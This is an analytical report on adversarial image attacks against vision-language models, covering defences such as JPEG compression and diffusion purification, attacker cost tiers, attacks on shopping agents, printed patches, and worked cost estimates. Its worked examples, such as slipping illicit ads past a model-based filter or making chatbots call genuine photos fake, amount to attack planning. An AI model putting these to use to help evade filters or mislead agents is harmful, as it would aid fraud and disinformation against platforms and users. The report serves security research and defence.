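JPEG compression is the defence an attacker is most likely to meet, because many services compress uploads to save storage. It discards fine detail that people barely notice, which may include much of a faint perturbation.

JPEG compression barely weakens some attacks. At quality 75 out of 100, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of images against GPT-4o, compared with 99% without compression. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VISTA at three quality levels on 50 images, and its success rate stayed between 90% and 96% on GPT-4o and GPT-5.

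The attack by Cao and colleagues was far more fragile. The table averages its success rate over five open models. The last column is an estimate because the paper did not measure what the defences cost an operator.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.8% | |
| Fewer colour levels | Rounds the pixel values | 65.0% | Almost no computing, coarser colours |
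| JPEG | Discards fine detail | 16.9% | Almost no computing, some lost detail |
| Learned filter (NRP) | Runs a network trained to remove perturbations | 13.2% | One extra network run per image |
| Purification (DiffPure) | Adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model | 7.2% | Many extra network runs, altered details |

The smaller budget probably explains part of this fragility. M-Attack-V2's random crops may also favour coarser patterns that survive compression. No experiment has separated these causes, so an operator shouldn't assume that JPEG will stop a current attack.

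Blurring works better against VISTA. Replacing each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 62% on GPT-4o and from 94% to 56% on GPT-5. Using the median instead gave 78% and 64%, and adding random noise gave 68% on both. At 56%, each success costs the attacker about 1.7 times as much as at 94%. But blur also makes small print harder to read, which may hurt the operator more than the extra cost hurts the attacker.

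Enlarging the 224-pixel-wide images to 512 or 768 pixels left VISTA's success rate at 90% or above. This test doesn't show what happens when a product shrinks a large photograph.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images through the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and 92% of the attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the interfaces' processing doesn't destroy the perturbations. However, the 92% figure is a poor estimate of the success rate for a new image, because the researchers selected the images and the same attack averaged only 79% in their main test.

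### Purification by a diffusion model

Purification is much more effective than compression, but only a strong setting stops M-Attack-V2 almost completely:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Zhao and colleagues note that the strong setting comes close to generating a new image. That might work for a product that only sorts photographs into broad categories, but probably not for one that reads receipts or number plates, because the diffusion model may replace the original characters with plausible but wrong ones.

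The computing cost of purification is likely to matter less than the delay and the new errors it causes. If purification takes one second on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour, it adds about 0.06 cents per image, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI charges to process a 1024×1024 image.

Cao and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered BLIP-2's accuracy on unrelated questions from 85% to 65% but raised InstructBLIP's from 86% to 94%. All these images contained perturbations, so the figures combine the harm from compression with the benefit of weakening the attack. An operator would also need to measure accuracy on ordinary uploads.

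### Attackers who expect the defence

None of the three papers describes adapting its attack to the defences. The researchers made the images first and applied the defences afterwards, so an attacker who expects a particular defence may do better than these results suggest.

NVIDIA describes the usual way to adapt an attack, called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker randomly moves, rotates or brightens the image so that the final perturbation works under many conditions. The attacker can also apply compression and blur in the same way. With ten variants per step, the computing cost of PRAFAttack would rise from 6 cents per image to at most about 60 cents.

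Adapting to purification is likely to take much more time and memory, because the attacker has to compute gradients through a diffusion model that runs many times on each image. Purification also adds different random noise each time, so a perturbation that survives it once may fail the next time.

### Smaller budgets and human viewers

How much success an attacker gives up by lowering ε depends heavily on the victim. The table gives results for VISTA-Victim, which queries the target, and for M-Attack-V2:

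| Attack and victim | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Victim, GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 97% |
| VISTA-Victim, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| VISTA-Victim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 70% |
| M-Attack-V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| M-Attack-V2, Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Halving the perturbation budget ε from 16/255 to 8/255 barely affects the cost per success on Grok 4.7 but multiplies it by 14 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA also loses its advantage on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the smaller budget, succeeding on 5% of images, the same as FOA-Attack and one percentage point more than M-Attack.

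Human inspection is a weak defence even at the larger budget. At ε = 16/255, viewers spotted 42% of M-Attack-V2's images and wrongly flagged 2% of untouched ones. At ε = 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. If one upload in 1,000 were adversarial, moderators with the same error rates would remove about 50 untouched images for each adversarial one they caught at the larger budget, and about 250 at the smaller.

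### New versions of the victim

M-Attack's published success rates have fallen on OpenAI's models and risen on Anthropic's. All the tests below used 100 image pairs and the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3:

| Victim | Tested by | Success rate | Answers with roughly one keyword or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 96% | 87% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | Zhao and colleagues | 98% | 89% |
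| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 85% | 91% |

The decline on OpenAI's models is probably real. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o in 2025, and the two groups in the table got almost the same result on GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for newer ones, but a stricter judge can't explain most of the drop, because M-Attack still scored 95% on Grok 4.7 and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash with the new judge. With 1,000 pairs, the rate on GPT-6 Astra was even lower, at 28%.

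The rise on Anthropic's models is harder to measure because neither group tested both versions of Claude Sonnet. The groups also used different judges and target images, and may have run M-Attack with different settings. Still, these differences would have to be very large to turn 9% into 85%, and the keyword matches show the same gap. Other results also suggest that newer Claude models are easier to fool. M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the judge changed there too. Using the stricter threshold of 0.5, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that M-Attack fooled Claude 4.7 on 52.7% of images.

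One possible reason is that Anthropic's newer vision encoder resembles the public encoders more closely, but no one can check this unless Anthropic publishes details of the encoder. Until then, a success rate on one version is a poor guide to the rate on the next, even for the same developer.

Images prepared in advance can keep working after new models come out. For the test with 1,000 pairs, Zhao and colleagues used FOA-Attack images that the attack's developers had already released. The attack dates from 2025, so the images are probably older than the models tested. They still succeeded on 36% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra, 33% against GPT-6.1 Sol, 78% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 91% against Grok 4.7. These rates were all higher than those of M-Attack images made for the test.

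### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before answering. This has so far done little to protect them from attacks, although it might help them detect that something is wrong with an image. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-o3, which can also zoom in on parts of an image. In one example, GPT-o3 marked the centre of the image as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target.

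More reasoning didn't protect the model much either. On GPT-5, M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 93% at high. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 100%, 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. Zhao and colleagues note that reasoning in text doesn't change the visual features from the encoder, so if those features already represent a car instead of a dog, the model will reason about a car.

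Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found more variation. VISTA-Proxy, which doesn't query the target, succeeded on 81% of images against GPT-o3 and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, FOA-Attack's success rate was 20% without extended thinking and 13% with it, while M-Attack's was 9% without and 10% with it. With 100 images, both differences could be due to chance.

The models in these tests only had to describe the image, a task that does little to make them check whether it has been altered. An operator could tell the model to look for tampering or to compare the image with other information, but this would lengthen answers and cause some false alarms. The GPT-6 models in the main M-Attack-V2 test also ran at low reasoning effort, so higher settings might give different results.

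### Attacks on web agents

A seller can put an image in front of a shopping agent by uploading a product photograph, and an advertiser can do so by buying a banner. The agent receives the image as part of a screenshot, possibly resized. For the attack to succeed, the agent must then choose the wrong item or click in the wrong place.

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a test shop in which agents bought products without human help. The attacker could alter one product image at ε = 16/255. Each condition had 630 trials:

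| Attack | Wrong purchases, LLaVA-1.5 | Wrong purchases, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Gradient attack with full access (BIM) | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| Same, from a random start (PGD) | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| Attack computed on four CLIP encoders | 66.9% | 15.5% |

The paper reports the last three rows as attack success rates, but each figure is the share of trials without a correct purchase, so it includes errors the agents would have made anyway. Subtracting the first row leaves a gain of about 57 points for the best attack on LLaVA and 14 for the best on Qwen. LLaVA's encoder also comes from the CLIP family, which gives the surrogates an unusual advantage.

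Attacks on commercial agents have had mixed results. Paredes La Torre cites an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, who reported success rates of up to 75% against agents built on GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. Some of their attacks targeted a separate captioning model to which the attacker had full access, so products without such a model may be harder to attack.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested whether altered images could make agents choose the more expensive of two products, using 200 scenarios based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. One version of the attack succeeded in 9% to 13% of cases against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models only had to select a position on the screen in a single turn, which is easier to attack than a complete purchase. An open agent chose the more expensive product in 32% of cases when it had a plain "Best Deal" label, compared with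 4% on the unaltered page.

The attacker's chances also depend on the product being promoted. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) found that its attack usually worked better on images that the agent already tended to choose. A seller with a competitive product therefore has a better chance than one promoting something the agent would normally ignore.

An attack may also depend on the layout of the page. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) placed one altered image at a single decision point and ran an agent through complete tasks on 13 websites. Its main results come from the same page renderings that the attacker used to optimise the image, but a real page may change with every visit. The attack was least successful on home services, where users often ask for attributes such as a babysitter's experience. Giving an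 agent reliable written attributes may therefore be a useful defence.

Getting the image in front of a vulnerable agent can easily cost more than making it. Suppose that 1,000 views of a banner cost $5 and that one view in 100 comes from a vulnerable agent. Each view by a vulnerable agent then costs 50 cents, and if the image works one time in ten, each successful attack costs $5. A seller who uploads the image to an existing listing avoids paying for views but risks losing the account.

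Some agents also store images from past conversations. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) altered images in dialogues to attack this long-term memory. Each image took 10 to 15 minutes on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, which costs 33 to 50 cents at $2 an hour. The attacker must also get the images into a conversation that the agent will remember.

### Cameras and printed patches

When a camera takes the picture, the attacker cannot edit the image file directly. Attackers usually use an adversarial patch instead, a printed pattern that covers a small area. The patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount because people don't expect a sticker to match its background.

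NVIDIA made such a patch for its traffic-light example but considers a physical version unlikely to work, because it must be placed with pixel accuracy. Lighting, shadows and camera noise can also spoil the effect. Expectation over transformation makes a patch more robust to such changes, but the attacker still has to print it and test it with a similar camera. Ten one-hour rounds of testing, with labour at $75 an hour, would cost $750, as much as the computing for 12,500 PRAFAttack images.

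Making a model miss an object is easier than making it see one the attacker has chosen. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a patch against VLMs that process infrared images. In the paper's examples, CLIP identified people with at least 96% confidence before the patch was added and labelled them as zebras, giraffes and other things afterwards. The patch only has to push the model's representation away from "person", and the attacker can reuse one design in many scenes. These examples don't give a success rate, and the attacker still needs material that an infrared camera can detect.

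*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead puts written instructions for the model in the physical scene. Legible words need less exact placement than a pixel pattern, but passers-by may notice them.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller wants a shopping agent built on GPT-6 Astra to mistake one product for another. The seller uses M-Attack-V2, which took 140 seconds per image in timings by Wang, Ma and colleagues. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 8 cents per image. Suppose also that each listing costs $2 to post, including the seller's time.

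Each row applies one more reduction to the success rate:

| Condition | Basis | Success rate | Computing per success | With listing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, 100 pairs | Measured | 60% | $0.13 | $3.47 |
| Larger test, 1,000 pairs | Measured | 53% | $0.15 | $3.92 |
| ε = 8/255 instead of 16/255 | Measured drop from 68% to 44% | 34% | $0.23 | $6.07 |
| JPEG compression | Measured on GPT-4o | 34% | $0.24 | $6.19 |
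| All keywords must match | Measured at ε = 16/255 | 11% | $0.70 | $18 |
| The agent acts on the mistake half the time | Assumed | 5.7% | $1.40 | $36 |
| Moderators remove 27% of the images | Measured on warned viewers | 4.1% | $1.93 | $50 |

The success rate falls by a factor of about 14, but the computing costs less than $2 per success. Nearly all of the $50 goes to posting listings that don't work. A seller who could test images on a copy of the agent before posting them would save most of that money.

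The calculation treats the reductions as independent, which probably makes the final rate too low, because an image strong enough to produce every keyword is also more likely to survive compression and mislead the agent. But the assumption that the agent acts on the mistake half the time could make the rate too high. If it did so one time in ten, each success would cost about $250.

Strong purification would change the result more than any other measure here. If it weakened the attack on GPT-6 Astra as much as it did on GPT-4o, replacing JPEG with purification would lower the final success rate to 0.3% and raise the cost per success to about $700. That may still be worth paying for a seller, because one working photograph can mislead every vulnerable agent that visits the listing. With 1,000 such visits, the cost would be about 70 cents per misled agent.

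## Which attackers can afford which attacks

Almost any attacker can afford an image attack. The computing for each altered image costs 6 cents, so $20 pays for more than 300. Attackers differ much more in their skill, the number of accounts they control and their influence over what the model receives. Some also have no reason to alter images.

### Five kinds of attacker

RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers by "operational capacity" on a scale from OC1 to OC5. Each level stands for a number of people with a certain experience, budget and amount of time to spend on one operation. RAND first published the scale in 2024 for thieves of AI model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use it again for thieves of research ideas. It also works for image attacks, with some changes:

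| Attacker | RAND level | Money | People and patience | Skill | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Below OC1 | $20 | One person, one evening | Can use a chatbot and an image editor | One chatbot account |
| Petty fraudster | OC1 | $1,000 | One person, several days | Knows a fraud that pays, can follow instructions | A few seller accounts |
| Skilled individual | OC2 | $10,000 | One person, several weeks | Can adapt machine-learning code | Own hardware, a few accounts |
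| Organised criminal group | OC3 | $1 million | Ten people, several months | Specialists in code, fraud and stolen accounts | Thousands of accounts |
| State service | OC4 | $10 million | 100 people, a year | Experts in every relevant field | Legal cover, intercepted communications |

The budgets and staffing from OC1 upwards are RAND's. The other entries are assumptions, because RAND's scale describes skill in information security, and someone who can break into a network may know nothing about vision encoders. OC5 is 1,000 people with up to $1 billion and several years, far more than any image attack needs.

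RAND also places insiders in OC3. A disgruntled employee has much less money than a criminal group, but makes up for it with access that most outside attackers lack.

### What holds each attacker back

The next table shows what is likely to stop each attacker first. "Access" covers control over the model's input, a view of its output and knowledge of which model a product uses. "Method" means no published attack reliably achieves the attacker's goal. "Motive" means the attacker could carry out the attack but has little to gain from it, or has an easier way to the same end. The entries are rough judgements based on the costs and success rates in the earlier sections.

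| Attack | Casual user | Petty fraudster | Skilled individual | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with readable text, from own account | Patience | Nothing | Nothing | Motive | Motive |
| Faint pixel changes, one photograph misdescribed | Skill | Skill | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The same, guided by many queries to the victim | Skill | Skill | Accounts | Nothing | Nothing |
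| Tens of thousands of altered images on a platform | Skill | Accounts | Accounts | Access | Motive |
| Altered product photograph against a shopping agent | Motive | Skill | Access | Access | Motive |
| Exact phrase from pixels, product built on an open model | Skill | Skill | Access | Access | Nothing |
| Exact phrase from pixels, closed model | Skill | Skill | Method | Method | Access |
| Printed patch that fools a camera | Skill | Skill | Patience | Motive | Access |

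The table doesn't list money, but some of the resources it does list can be bought, most clearly skill. A week of an engineer's time costs $3,000, three times the petty fraudster's budget. If an AI coding agent cuts the set-up cost to $170, the fraudster can easily afford it. The "skill" entries in the fraudster's column are therefore the most likely to change soon.

Some of the obstacles are weaker than they seem. A skilled individual who sends many queries to the victim model may lose accounts, but can probe a free local model instead. In the VISTA tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, probing a local model lowered the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 70% to 64%.

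A criminal group has no reason to attempt many jailbreaks, because it can run an open model with its refusals removed. The group then doesn't have to disguise its requests and leaves no record with a provider.

A state service could make a closed model output an exact phrase by stealing the model's weights. Attackers with full access to open models forced the text they wanted in about 90% of cases, and a service with stolen weights could compute its images in the same way. The theft would be expensive, though, and the weights are worth far more than a few misleading images, so this would be an odd reason to steal them. An insider might get the same access for free.

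### What better perturbations cannot buy

An attacker can hire an engineer, but can't always buy control over the question that accompanies the image. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ask how much an attacker could achieve with a perfect perturbation. Their hypothetical attacker can always show people one image while the model receives another, and the model answers honestly about the image it received.

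Even this attacker fails if no image would lead an honest model to the desired answer. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker wants Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to spread a rumour that a living billionaire has died. If a user asks who died today, Grok finds nothing to support the rumour and rejects it, however much the attacker spends on computing.

The attack works if the attacker also writes the question. The attacker posts an image of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered so that Grok processes it as a portrait of a particular man, and asks who it is. Grok correctly names the man in the portrait. Readers see his name under the headline and wrongly conclude that he is the billionaire who died.

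Attackers who don't write the question have to guess what people will ask the model. That is easy for a photograph of a disputed event, because many people will ask whether it is real. It is harder for a shopping agent, whose instructions come from the customer and the operator.

### One person, one GPU and one photograph

Suppose one person wants chatbots to call a genuine news photograph fake. They rent a GPU for $2 an hour and plan to post the altered photograph on social media, where other users may ask a chatbot about it.

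Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing. They altered each one so that versions of CLIP represented it much like the words "fake news", and then asked each of six models five times whether it was authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the photographs fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT 5.4 in 67.5%, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. These rates are rough because they come from only eight photographs, which the researchers chose. A model may also call a genuine photograph fake without any attack.

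The researchers deliberately used an old method, plain projected gradient descent, with a faint perturbation (ε = 8/255), but ran it for 15,000 steps per image, 50 times the usual number. If each step took as long as one of M-Attack's, an image would take between 18 and 90 minutes, depending on the hardware, and cost between 60 cents and $3. The person could therefore make ten versions for at most $30.

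An attacker may need to try several versions of an altered photograph. When PRAFAttack starts from SPARK's output, it succeeds on 17% to 38% of photographs against GPT-6.1 Sol, depending on the image collection. Five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to between 61% and 91%. But if the attack could never work on half of all photographs, more attempts could not raise that chance above 50%. Photographs with prominent writing are especially difficult to attack. For a picture of a medicine box, Zhang and colleagues needed ε = 32/255, which makes the changes easier for people to notice.

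Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test images through a model's programming interface or a private social media account before publishing only the ones that work. A few dozen such tests cost well under a dollar.

The attempt costs less than $50 in computing and queries, plus perhaps $170 for set-up with a coding agent. A petty fraudster can afford this, and so can a skilled individual, who has a far larger budget and can do the set-up alone. The attacker also needs an audience that trusts the chatbot more than other sources, but can't rent one the way they can rent computing time.

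### A group with 50,000 images

Suppose a criminal group wants to get 50,000 advertisements for forbidden goods past a platform's image filter. The filter uses Gemini 4 Argon, and an advertisement passes if the model describes it as the harmless picture the group has chosen. PRAFAttack achieved this on 45.5% of image pairs in the laboratory, and at that rate about 22,750 advertisements would pass.

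| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 6 cents per image | Measured time at $2 per GPU-hour | $3,000 |
| One week of an engineer's time | Assumed | $3,000 |
| 5,000 accounts at $5, with ten images each | Assumed | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$31,000** |

Each advertisement that passes costs $1.36, and accounts make up four-fifths of the bill. The group is past the roughly 22,000 images at which training its own generator breaks even. A warm start would cut the computing cost to about $1,000, but the $2,000 saved would pay for only 400 of the 5,000 accounts.

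Access to the model would save more. If the group could test each image on the model for half a cent, it would post only the 22,750 that work and need 2,275 accounts. The total cost would fall to about $17,600, or 77 cents per success.

Ten images per account may be optimistic. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang et al., 2019) reports just over 4,000 evasive advertising images on two Chinese platforms, and 3,552 accounts that had helped to spread them. Criminals had taken over 1,676 of these accounts from ordinary users. At one account per image, the group would spend $256,000 without testing, or about $11 per success. It could still afford that from a budget of $1 million. A skilled individual with $10,000 could afford neither version, though they could easily pay for the computing.

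The 45.5% success rate may be an underestimate for this goal, because the group needs only a harmless description, not a particular one. Zhang and colleagues made 100 images by altering ten explicit photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears. Two commercial filters passed all 100, and three image generators accepted between 70% and 100% of requests to redraw them as cartoons. Ten photographs are a small basis for a forecast about 50,000, but the results suggest that filters are easier to fool than the calculation assumes.

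### What real attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers mostly beat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore given little priority to defences against optimised attacks. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case involving adversarial examples.

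Apruzzese and colleagues examined data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the pages used tricks that phishers have known for decades.

The group also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who values time more than queries would have preferred the third-placed team's approach. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human labour.

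Facebook's spam detection, the group's other example, has several layers. The first ones block attacks in bulk, including repeated probing, and few posts reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't find out immediately whether an attempt worked. If similar layers removed nine in ten of the advertisements that fooled the image filter in the example above, each remaining one would cost $13.63 instead of $1.36.

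Criminals do alter images, however. Yuan and colleagues searched about four million images and found that advertisers of sexual services and other illicit products had added noise, texture or blur, or removed the colour. People could easily see the changes, but the advertisers didn't mind as long as the pictures still attracted customers. Of the images that fooled at least one of four well-known detectors, 35.6% fooled all four. One campaign used 1,325 such images. These advertisers had the patience and accounts for bulk attacks, and apparently found ordinary image effects good enough.

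More recent sources largely agree. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial examples have mostly remained a theoretical curiosity. OffSeq's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* lists no known use of Cisco's method for making degraded text readable to models, though a single listing is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. None of these works documents a real attack on a deployed VLM that used an optimised image.

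People have misused image models on a large scale without adversarial images. According to Zhang and colleagues, users in late 2025 prompted Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women.

### Cheaper methods or unnoticed attacks

One explanation for the scarce evidence is that attackers have cheaper methods. The phishing pages and the blurred advertisements support this, as do the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of AI research, who rated exposed passwords, careless configuration and deception of staff as feasible routes even for the weakest attackers. A group that wants to corrupt a company's image system may find it easier to steal an employee's password than to alter pixels.

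The other explanation is that optimised images are already in use and nobody has noticed. An incident database records only what somebody recognises and reports. If a chatbot calls a real photograph a fake, most people will assume the chatbot is wrong. Viewers missed most of M-Attack-V2's images even when they knew some pictures had been altered. Anyone could see the blur in the advertisements Yuan and colleagues studied, but the team still had to build its own detection tool to find them, at a rate of about one in 1,000 images.

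The older evidence also comes from a time when these attacks worked badly. The 2023 attack on Bard succeeded on 22% of images, and few people then relied on a chatbot to check photographs. Cheaper methods and weak attacks therefore explain the lack of incidents before 2023 better than poor detection does. For 2026, the available evidence fits both explanations. Apruzzese and colleagues said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

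A large platform could test the second explanation cheaply. It could purify a random sample of uploads with a diffusion model, have a VLM describe each image before and after, and inspect the images whose described subject changes completely. Strong purification stops M-Attack-V2 almost completely, so the test should reveal most altered images. For 10,000 uploads, purification would cost about $6 and the 20,000 descriptions about $100, excluding the price of the VLM's answers. If none of the images were adversarial, the platform could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 uploads were, plus a small allowance for those the test misses.

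### Cost against motive

Attackers don't choose a method because it is cheap in absolute terms. They compare it with the next best one. An attacker gains from optimising an image if

(p_o − p_c) × V > c

where p_o is the success rate of an optimised image, p_c that of a crude one, V the value of a success and c the extra cost of optimising.

Suppose blur and noise get one advertisement in three past a filter at no cost, and optimised pixels get two in three past it. If optimising an image costs 6 cents, it pays when a successful advertisement is worth more than 18 cents. Spreading $3,000 of engineering over 10,000 images adds 30 cents to each, which raises the threshold to $1.08. Over 100 images, the threshold is about $90. A group that posts in bulk could easily have a reason to optimise, while a small fraudster would stay with blur and noise.

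In this sense, cost and motive can't be separated. Computing is already too cheap to deter anyone, but the gain over a crude method can be too small to justify learning a new one. Better filters will increase that gain. If the platform learns to recognise blur and noise and p_c falls to zero, the threshold for the bulk advertiser drops from $1.08 to $0.54. Something similar may be happening on X, which tightened its rules for editing images of women after the deepfakes. Zhang and colleagues then got round the stricter rules with altered images.

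Crude methods also fail when the image has to look unremarkable to people, who wouldn't trust a blurred news photograph, for example. The p_c in the inequality is then zero, so even an attack that rarely succeeds can be worth its cost. If attackers do use optimised images, they are more likely to use them in disputed photographs and product listings than in jailbreaks, where readable text works well.

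### Using the same attacks for protection

People who want to stop AI models from using their images can use the same methods at the same prices. Shahgir and colleagues mention making CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep automated programs out) harder for models to solve, hiding faces from recognition and preventing unauthorised training.

These users have two advantages over attackers. They control every pixel of their own images, which NVIDIA notes is rare for attackers, and they usually don't care which wrong answer the model gives. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the second advantage helps by altering photographs of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine. Four models named the intended wrong person for 22% to 54% of the 90 images, but failed to name the right person for 84% to 96%. In a separate trial, the search engines of Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic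 results for an altered photograph of a notorious murderer.

This attack costs an estimated 60 cents to $3 per image, so protecting 500 family photographs would cost $300 to $1,500. PRAFAttack would cost $30 for the same photographs, although its tests measured descriptions of objects rather than the recognition of people. Neither attack's tests show how well the images would work against dedicated facial-recognition software.

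An attacker with ten images may need only one success, but a person trying to protect ten photographs online is exposed if a model recognises any of them. If each photograph independently has an 84.4% chance of escaping recognition, all ten escape only 18% of the time. At 95.6%, the highest rate in the test, all ten escape 64% of the time. Friends may also post unaltered photographs of the person.

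The scraper can also respond after the owner has protected the photographs. If purification takes one second of GPU time per photograph, a scraper can clean a million photographs for about $560, while the owner would have paid about $60,000 to protect them with PRAFAttack. Perturbations are therefore most useful against scrapers that collect images indiscriminately and don't check for tampering.

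Some perturbations are designed to spoil a model's training rather than to make a finished model misread an image. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reports that these perturbations protect data well in standard test collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is still unclear whether they work on the more varied images that people publish. The paper also calls for guidelines that would let any data owner apply them.

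Most people who want this protection have the skills of the casual user, so they need a finished tool with the settings already chosen. Protecting one's own photographs is a legitimate purpose, so a developer could offer one openly and maintain it as models change. The petty fraudster could also use it in place of most of the skill that the pixel attacks now require.
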